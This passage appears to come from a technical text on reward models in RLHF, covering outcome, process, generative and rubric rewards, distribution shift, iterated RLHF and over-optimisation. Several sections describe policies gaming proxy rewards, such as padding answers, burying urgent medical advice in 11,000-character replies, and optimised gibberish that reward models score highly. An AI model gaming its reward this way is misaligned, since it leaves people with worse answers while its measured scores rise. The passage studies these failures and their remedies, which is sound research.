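The second step should give 59, but the final answer is still correct because 59 people also need six minibuses. A verifiable reward that checks only the answer would therefore give this solution full marks. The scores below are made up to show the calculations.

### Outcome and process reward models

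To train an outcome reward model, developers need solutions marked correct or incorrect, but they do not need pairs. They copy each solution's mark onto all its tokens and train the network to predict it at every one. Let r be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let pₜ be the predicted probability of a correct answer at token t of T. The loss is

loss = −(1/T) · Σₜ [ r·log pₜ + (1 − r)·log(1 − pₜ) ]

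The minibus solution has r = 1, so every token has a target of 1, including the wrong "58". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.4, the loss there is 0.92, and the update raises the probability. Lambert notes that this kind of training does not capture reasoning errors.

A model can still learn about errors indirectly. The loss is lowest when pₜ equals the share of solutions with the same beginning that end in a correct answer, and in most problems a wrong sum leads to a wrong answer. A trained model might therefore give 0.9 after the first step, 0.5 after the second and 0.95 at the end. Combining these three values into one reward for the solution gives 0.78 with the mean and 0.5 with the minimum.

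An outcome reward model looks much like PPO's value network, since both make a prediction at every token. But the outcome model learns from fixed labels, while the value network learns from the current policy's completions and must be updated as the policy changes.

For a process reward model, developers split the solution into steps, often at line breaks, and label each one. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that step i is correct, the loss is

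loss = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ·log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)·log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The labels for the minibus solution are 1, 0 and 1. The third step counts as correct because 58 people do need six minibuses. If the model predicts 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90, the loss is 0.38. The reward is 0.68 if we take the mean of the predictions and 0.20 if we take the minimum, which scores the whole solution by its worst step. Some versions add a neutral label for steps that neither help nor hurt.

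Step labels can come from people, other models or simulation, according to *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025). To simulate a label, developers have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often the final answer is right. This measures the step's effect on the answer rather than its correctness. It would probably miss the mistake in the example, since most continuations from "58 people" still reach six minibuses.

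### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its assessment as text. Many versions compare two completions and end with a verdict, A or B. The simplest training method treats the verdict as the next token to predict, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct letter. To train the reasoning as well, developers let the model write a full judgement and reward it through reinforcement learning when the verdict matches the label.

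*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's version, which can score any number of completions. The model first writes principles, which are the criteria that matter for the prompt. It then critiques the completions and gives each a score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts. Training starts with sampled judgements whose scores agreed with the known preferences, and continues with GRPO. The reward is 1 if the model scores the best completion above all the others, and −1 otherwise. This reward does not measure whether the principles or the critique make sense.

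One judgement of the minibus solution might note that the total should be 59 and give a score of 6. Another might miss the mistake and give 10, and a third might give 5. Developers can add up the scores from several judgements, here 21 out of a possible 30, which also produces a finer scale. DeepSeek's team trained a separate scalar model to rate the judgements and added up only the scores from the better half.

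Their 27-billion-parameter model averaged 69.9 on a set of reward model benchmarks with one judgement, 71.0 with 32 judgements, and 72.8 with 32 judgements and the filter. A Bradley–Terry model built on the same base averaged 68.6. But the Bradley–Terry model did better on the benchmark that tests for correct answers, scoring 66.7 against the generative model's 59.8, or 63.2 with filtered voting. Model size may matter too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, while generative models gained much more from scaling up to 32 billion.

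Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each completion, so developers have to convert an A-or-B verdict into a number. A common method is to compare the completion with a reference answer and use the probability of the verdict that favours the completion as the reward. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a similar method for yes-or-no judgements, in which the reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

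### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each criterion j a weight wⱼ, and a language model acting as judge sets cⱼ to 1 if the completion meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

reward = Σⱼ wⱼ·cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

They had stronger models write the criteria for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using a reference answer for each. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding common mistakes weigh 0.9. A rubric for the minibus problem might contain four criteria:

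- The answer is six minibuses (essential, 1.0): met.
- Every calculation is correct (important, 0.7): not met.
- The solution rounds up to a whole minibus (important, 0.7): met.
- The solution is easy to follow (optional, 0.3): met.

The reward is 2.0 / 2.7 = 0.74. Without the second criterion it would be 1.0, so the mistake lowers the reward only if the rubric has a criterion for it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious steps for this reason. A rubric whose only criterion is a correct answer is the same as a verifiable reward.

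Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but the developer can no longer see which criteria produced the score.

### Scalar and generative rewards in policy training

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more direct comparisons of scalar and generative reward models. They trained both from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same 40,500 human preference labels, then used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO. They turned the generative model's verdicts into two kinds of reward: the verdict's probability, and the number of other completions in the group that each completion beat.

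| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar | 30.5 | 7.0 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
| Generative, by probability | 31.4 | 7.8 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| Generative, by wins | 36.4 | 8.8 | 55.6 | 45.6 |

The generative model was clearly better at ranking completions on reward model benchmarks, but using its probabilities as rewards barely helped on open-ended chat. Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain that the model is often almost certain of its verdict after writing out its reasoning, so the probabilities bunch together and give little indication of how much better one completion is. Counting wins avoided this problem and beat the scalar reward by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 5.5 points with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

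The improvement may not come from the generative model alone. That model was also trained on people's written explanations of their choices, which the scalar model's training did not include. And the main comparison has no scalar model whose scores were converted into wins, so some of the gain may come from ranking itself. *SHE* (2025) also found a modest difference in a smaller test on online shopping search results. A scalar reward raised a measure of classification accuracy by 0.27 points, and a generative reward raised it by 0.62.

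### Rubric rewards in policy training

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with trained scalar reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They used each method to choose the better of two completions, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those choices with DPO. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored completions against the checklists, with small programs helping to check criteria such as whether a word appears in the text.

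| Source of the choices | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork scalar model, 27B | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM scalar model, 8B | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge without checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Checklists were the only method that improved scores on every benchmark, but the Skywork model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which test general requests. FollowBench and InFoBench measure how many of a prompt's requirements an answer satisfies, which is close to what a checklist rewards. The comparison between the last two rows is more convincing because the same judge did worse on all four benchmarks without a checklist.

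Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark that uses criteria written by physicians. When the reward came from a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10, the policy scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written without reference answers reached only 32.0%, so much of the benefit came from the information in the reference answers. The experiment did not include a scalar reward model trained on preferences, so it does not show that rubrics beat conventional RLHF.

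A policy can also score higher on a rubric while giving worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with weighted sums like the one above. The policy's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

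The researchers blame the sum, because it lets a policy make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting points for minor advice. They found signs of this before any training. Editing the model's answers to name an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into a few groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. If the minibus rubric grouped the answer with the calculations, the solution would lose the points for both, and its reward would fall from 0.74 to 0.37. In the medical experiment, the remedy raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and on the detailed criteria from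 32.1 to 35.0. The problem also depends on the subject. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained model's writing and dialogue.

### Whether the written reasons are sound

Written judgements let developers see when a reward model is right for a bad reason. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for adverts of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human experts, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini praised the answer for its emojis and its label "Under 100 Characters". Across the paper's benchmark, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave the experts' reasons almost 50% less often. The best models gave only about 40% of those reasons.

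When a reward model gives unsound reasons for correct verdicts, this may predict poor results in policy training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. On one of these, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. They then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Two reward models are too few to prove that the reasons made the difference. The judgments of soundness also depend on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided which of the reward models' reasons matched them.

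Training a reward model only on whether its verdicts are correct can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40% to 47%. When they rewarded only correct verdicts with sound reasons, the share fell to 29%. Wang, Liu and colleagues similarly multiplied a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons. Policies trained with their reward model improved by 7% on creative writing.

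Both groups measured whether a judge's reasons match reference reasons, not whether those reasons produced the verdict. A judge could choose an answer because it is longer and then write a sensible case for it. To test whether the reasons matter, researchers would have to change them and see whether the verdict changes too.

Writing reasons also does not always make a judge better for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared Qwen3 judges that reason before their verdict with judges that answer only A or B. They trained creative-writing policies with both kinds and rated the stories with a larger "gold" reward model, whose scores stood in for true quality. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the verdict-only judges produced policies with better peak performance in seven of eight settings.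 Across all eight, the verdict-only judges' policies led by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

Raychev and colleagues qualify this result. They trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, and the gold reward model gave only verdicts, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. When they used a different judge, it chose the stories from the verdict-only side in just 42 of 80 comparisons. The winning policies' stories were also not very varied, and in one setting 94% of them opened with the same line.

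### Cost and sensitivity to instructions

A generative reward model needs more compute than a scalar one because it writes a judgement token by token, whereas a scalar model only reads the completion once. *RLBFF* puts the difference at about two orders of magnitude in both training and use. Checking each rubric criterion separately multiplies the work. Viswanathan and colleagues sampled 25 scores from their judge for every criterion, which took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about three hours to train the policy. Sampling only five scores cut this to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, although the policy became less reliable on some of the harder constraints.

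The judge's instructions are also part of the reward, so changing them can change which completion wins. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on difficult chat comparisons. Its accuracy was 59.1% with no principles in the prompt, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles chosen because they had led to correct judgements. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, from 75.9% to 77.8%.

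Some judges tend to favour whichever completion comes first, or whichever comes second. Developers can detect this bias by judging every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained judges to prefer better-justified verdicts, which raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by as much as 14.8 points.

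## Distribution shift between the labelled text and the optimised text

Developers train a reward model on completions from earlier models, then use it to score completions from a policy that changes with every update. Distribution shift is the difference between the text the reward model was trained on and the text it scores. Many machine learning systems face distribution shift because the world changes after training. In RLHF, the reward model causes much of the shift, since its scores determine how the policy changes.

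### How optimisation selects for errors

A reward model's overestimates do more harm than its underestimates. If the model underrates a rare kind of completion, the policy writes that kind less often and loses little, but if the model overrates one, the policy writes it more often and the error affects a growing share of the output. Errors that average to zero on the labelled text can therefore average to a large overestimate on the text the trained policy writes.

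Unfamiliar text alone does not earn high scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a leading reward model gave random token strings an average score of −3.4, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, but it gave gibberish found by optimisation an average of up to 43.8.

The labels cover too few texts to rule out such errors. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of labelled prompts and outputs with the number of possible ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 possible texts of 100 tokens, so the labelled share is practically zero. Countless scoring functions fit the labels perfectly but disagree on unlabelled texts. The count exaggerates the problem, because most of those texts are nonsense that no language model would write, and a pretrained network generalises sensibly to much of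 the rest. But the training data contains nothing to correct the network where it generalises badly.

More labels from the same source help only up to a point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited labels if the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere. Training then finds the best fit to the labelled text, which is usually not the best fit to the policy's current text. Similarly, a straight line fitted to one stretch of a curve may be nearly right there and far off further along. In a small demonstration, the policy chose points on a plane and a tiny network learned the reward. The network ranked points well near the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved away.

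The labelled text may also differ from the policy's output before reinforcement learning begins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the labelled completions usually come from some model other than the reference policy. In one of their tests, a 52-billion-parameter model had written the labelled completions, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The KL penalty measures only drift from the reference policy, so it does not correct this initial difference.

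### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy pads one answer in a thousand with a long restatement of the question. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the reward model gives all other answers the same score, and that padded answers deserve that score too because the padding adds nothing. The reward model instead scores padded answers 5 points higher.

In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, 5 extra points of reward multiply a completion's weight by exp(5/β). With β = 0.5, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. The weight of padded answers rises from 0.001 to 22, while the other answers keep a total weight of 0.999. Padded answers therefore make up 22/23, or 96%, of the output, at a KL divergence of 6.4 nats.

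The fault would barely lower held-out accuracy, the share of unseen test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, because only about 0.2% of random pairs from the reference policy include a padded answer. If a reward model ranked 70% of the other pairs correctly and got every pair with a padded answer wrong, its accuracy would be 69.9% instead of 70%. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, chance alone typically changes the result by more than a percentage point.

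| β | Share of padded answers | KL divergence (nats) | Mean squared error on the policy's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 6.4 | 23.9 |

Rarity gives only limited protection, because padded answers reach half the output when 5/β equals the logarithm of the odds against them. At odds of 999 to 1, this logarithm is 6.9, so they reach half the output at β = 0.72. If they were a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, the required value of 5/β would only double, and they would reach half the output at β = 0.36.

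The exact solution assumes perfect optimisation, but in practice the policy has to find padding by sampling, which may not take long. With 16 completions for each of 1,000 prompts, the policy would write about 16 padded answers. Each would score far above its group's average, so GRPO would make padding more likely in the next batch. Best-of-n sampling returns a padded answer whenever the draws include one, which happens 1.6% of the time for n = 16 and 63% of the time for n = 1,000.

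### Small average error, large regret

A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy, measured here by true reward minus the KL penalty. All answers in the example are equally good, so the best policy is the reference policy. The trained policy has moved 6.4 nats away from it with no gain in true reward, so at β = 0.5 its regret is 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2 points. The regret would be higher if padded answers were also worse than other answers. Yet the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's text was only 0.001 × 5² = 0.025.

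A low average error on the training distribution therefore does not guarantee low regret. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a bound that shows what else matters:

regret ≤ constant × C × √ε

Here ε is the reward model's mean squared error on completions from the reference policy. C measures coverage, or how well the reference policy's text represents the text that training might produce. It is the largest value of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all completions and all policies π within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

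The objective limits the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy. The trained policy must do at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, which incurs no penalty. If all learned scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy can gain at most 2R in score, so its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Within this limit, no completion becomes more than C times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The mean squared error in the score gap between two completions therefore grows by a factor of at most C², and its square root by a factor of at most C.

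In the example, padded answers become 957 times as likely, and the mean squared error grows by the same factor, from 0.025 to 23.9. The bound is very loose. C is at least 957, so C × √ε is at least 150, while the actual regret is 3.2. The formula shows which quantities matter, but a developer could not use it to predict the outcome of a particular run. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

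### Coverage and the KL penalty

A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small C, because KL divergence is an average and can stay small even when a small part of the policy's output changes enormously. For example, a policy could give 1% of its probability to a completion that is e^100 times rarer under the reference policy and still have a KL divergence of only about 1 nat. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C is moderate. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, however, no completion can be more than exp(d/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, where d is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so halving β squares this limit.

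Poor coverage does more harm in DPO, which trains only on the labelled pairs and never samples from the policy. Song and colleagues construct a case with three possible completions, of which the reference policy writes only A and B. Suppose DPO learns a policy whose implied rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low. This small error leaves the gap between the two rewards exactly right, but at β = 0.5 it reduces the combined probability of A and B to e^(−0.2), or 82%. The other 18% goes to the third completion, which nobody has judged. At β = 0.1, the third completion gets 63%.

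RLHF avoids this failure because it computes the KL penalty on completions sampled from the policy. When Song and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's summaries won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, up from 44.4%. The KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats.

The labelled text does not have to cover everything the policy might write. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the best policy as both necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset in a simplified version of the problem. The coverage needed depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty, so *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) defines coverage separately for each value of β.

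*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) traces how theoretical guarantees under this weaker condition improved from a regret proportional to 1/√n, for n comparisons, to one proportional to 1/n. Ten times as many labels would then cut the bound on regret tenfold rather than about threefold. However, ordinary RLHF may not have such guarantees. Song and colleagues note that an earlier proof relied on explicit pessimism (assuming the worst about poorly covered completions) in a form that requires too much computation for language models. They conjecture that the KL penalty cannot replace this pessimism.

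Best-of-n sampling faces a similar constraint. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that any method that chooses among a language model's samples has a limit on the reward it can achieve, however much computation it uses. The limit depends on how well the language model covers good completions and on the reward model's mean squared error. Best-of-n can reach the limit only if coverage meets a strict condition and the developer chooses n well.

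### Reward models that agree on test data but not elsewhere

If the labels don't determine scores on unfamiliar text, reward models trained on the same labels should score that text differently. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again varying the seed, which gave 25 per task and size.

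The 25 reward models performed almost identically on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of n summaries and scored its picks with the other models.

| n | Score from the model that picked | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
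|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.2 points above a random summary, while reward models with different pretraining scored the same picks only 1.7 points above. About a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that did the picking. That share was much the same with only two summaries to choose from, so choosing from more summaries widened the gap in points but not as a share of the gain. The share was no smaller for 3-billion-parameter reward models than for 220-million-parameter ones.

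Disagreement over which summary is best is weaker evidence of error than disagreement over scores, since several of the 64 summaries may be about equally good. But when the researchers sampled five completions per prompt from the policy during reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of them became less alike as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit leanings from their base model, although here the base models differed only in their pretraining seed.

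When reward models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and all be wrong. For example, all the reward models in one group rewarded ever longer summaries, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the error.

### Labelling the policy's own completions

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off in how often to do this. Developers who collect new labels too often waste information in the ones they have, but if they wait too long, the policy produces text on which the reward model is unreliable, and they may not notice without labels for that text.

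Waiting also makes the new labels less informative. In the padding example, only a pair with one padded and one ordinary answer can show that padding is overrated. Among 1,000 random pairs, the reference policy would produce about two of these. A policy that pads half its answers would produce 500, but one that pads 96% would produce only 83, because in most pairs both answers would be padded. A policy that pads 99.9% would again produce about two. The same paper warns that errors become hard to correct once the policy stops writing diverse alternatives.

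One way to avoid this problem is to pair the policy's completions with older ones. In the example, comparing 1,000 padded answers with 1,000 answers from the reference policy would make nearly every label informative. This works only if both completions in each pair answer the same prompt.

### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Iterated RLHF repeats the cycle of labelling, reward model training and policy training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied whether this prevents over-optimisation, which means training past the point where raising the proxy reward stops raising the true reward. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts, and they ran most versions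 of the experiment with eight random seeds.

Additional rounds reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at those distances when each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed, although most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

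Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

- **Labels.** Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a sample from all rounds of the same size, did less well. The sample was only slightly better than the newest labels alone, so much of the benefit of pooling probably came from having more data.
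- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the weights of the reward models from successive rounds was no better overall than using the latest one, at least with the 70-million-parameter models. With 160 million parameters, combining scores came close to pooling the labels.
- **Starting policy.** Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and their average gold score stayed below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement, but did not rescue the worst runs.

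The padding example helps explain the failure to recover. A better reward model can score padding correctly, but a policy that has almost stopped writing anything else produces few better answers to reinforce. Restarting restores variety to the answers but discards the previous round's progress.

Average scores also showed only part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the two distributions diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point. New labels made the reward model reliable over a wider range of text, but the next round of optimisation could still move the policy outside that range.

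Existing theory does not guarantee that further rounds would converge. The process reaches a stable point if retraining the reward model on the resulting policy's completions produces the same reward model. Known proofs of steady convergence require that a small change in the reward cause only a small change in the policy's output, and Wolf and colleagues note that PPO does not generally satisfy this. Their experiments also used very small models, simulated labels and an unusually weak KL penalty of β = 0.0001, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large models trained on human labels.

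### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting tries to correct the shift without new labels. It gives each old pair a weight equal to how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair than the model that originally wrote it:

w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x)]

Here π₀ is the original model. Multiplying each pair's loss by w makes the average loss on the old pairs an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the current policy. The human labels remain valid because the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ does not depend on which model generated them.

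But the estimate can be extremely noisy. With 1,000 labelled pairs in the padding example, about two would contain one padded and one ordinary answer. Reweighting the data to match the trained policy would give each of these pairs a weight of about 42, and each pair of ordinary answers a weight of 0.002. Those two labels would almost entirely determine how the new reward model scores padded answers relative to ordinary ones, so a mistake in either could make the correction fail. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove for their method accordingly grows in proportion to the largest weight.

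They reduce the noise by shrinking the weights towards 1. In their language experiments, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007. They also retrained the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they moved the KL penalty's reference point to the current policy because they expected the new reward model to be accurate there.

On Reddit summaries, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. A 6.9-billion-parameter model improved from 64.9% to 79.8%. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three points for each of two models. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

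A separate test on the 1-billion-parameter model shows where the improvement came from.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounted for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, without any change to the reward model, as expected with such heavily shrunken weights. Moving the reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, but lowering β in standard PPO did not match the full method. Each row comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

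Other methods adapt the reward model to the policy's new completions. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes doing this continually during PPO and reports faster training and better results on a separate test set. Ackermann and colleagues also tried a method that generates synthetic labels for the policy's latest completions and retrains the reward model on them. On summaries it averaged 57.1%, below standard PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely between runs. Training on new completions exposes the reward model to the kind of text it has to score, but labels made without new human judgement may repeat the model's mistakes.

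Importance weighting also requires the probability of every labelled completion under the model that wrote it. A developer who labels completions from a single known model can compute these probabilities, but they are often impossible to recover for pooled public collections such as the one used to train Skywork-Reward-V2.

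## How true quality rises and then falls as the reward is optimised

A policy usually improves when it starts training against a reward model, but over-optimisation can later reverse the gain while the proxy reward keeps rising. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and so does better on them than on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy, as Lambert points out, really has become better at earning a high proxy reward, but that reward no longer tracks quality. Testing the policy on new prompts can reveal overfitting, but it cannot reveal over-optimisation if the same reward model gives the scores.

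Researchers usually use Goodhart's law to describe the problem. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams as an example. Results normally reflect what students know, but some students will cheat if the incentives are strong enough. The law does not specify how much optimisation is safe or how far quality will fall.

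### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the rise and fall directly would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by having a reward model play the part of the people. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward model. The experiment had three steps:

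1. They sampled pairs of completions and had the gold model label 100,000 of them, always preferring the completion it scored higher. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing.
2. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining labels.
3. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

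Researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" from ten samples and a description of a tornado from 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores for a single prompt jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

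### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues expressed the average gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's average score is set at zero, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants α and β describe the early rise and the later decline. Their values differ by method and reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

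For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats. By the usual formula, best-of-n reaches 4 nats when n is about 147.

| KL divergence (nats) | n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 |

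In this example, drawing 22,000 samples gives no better result than drawing six.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. Reducing β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training. The gold score also declines more gradually than for best-of-n, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence rather than four times.

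Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test. They chose it using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

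The law for reinforcement learning also predicts how iterated RLHF affects the gold score. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add, the final gold score is β·d·log k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. Wolf and colleagues' later experiments fit this pattern loosely, since most of their improvement came in the first three rounds.

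### What moves the peak

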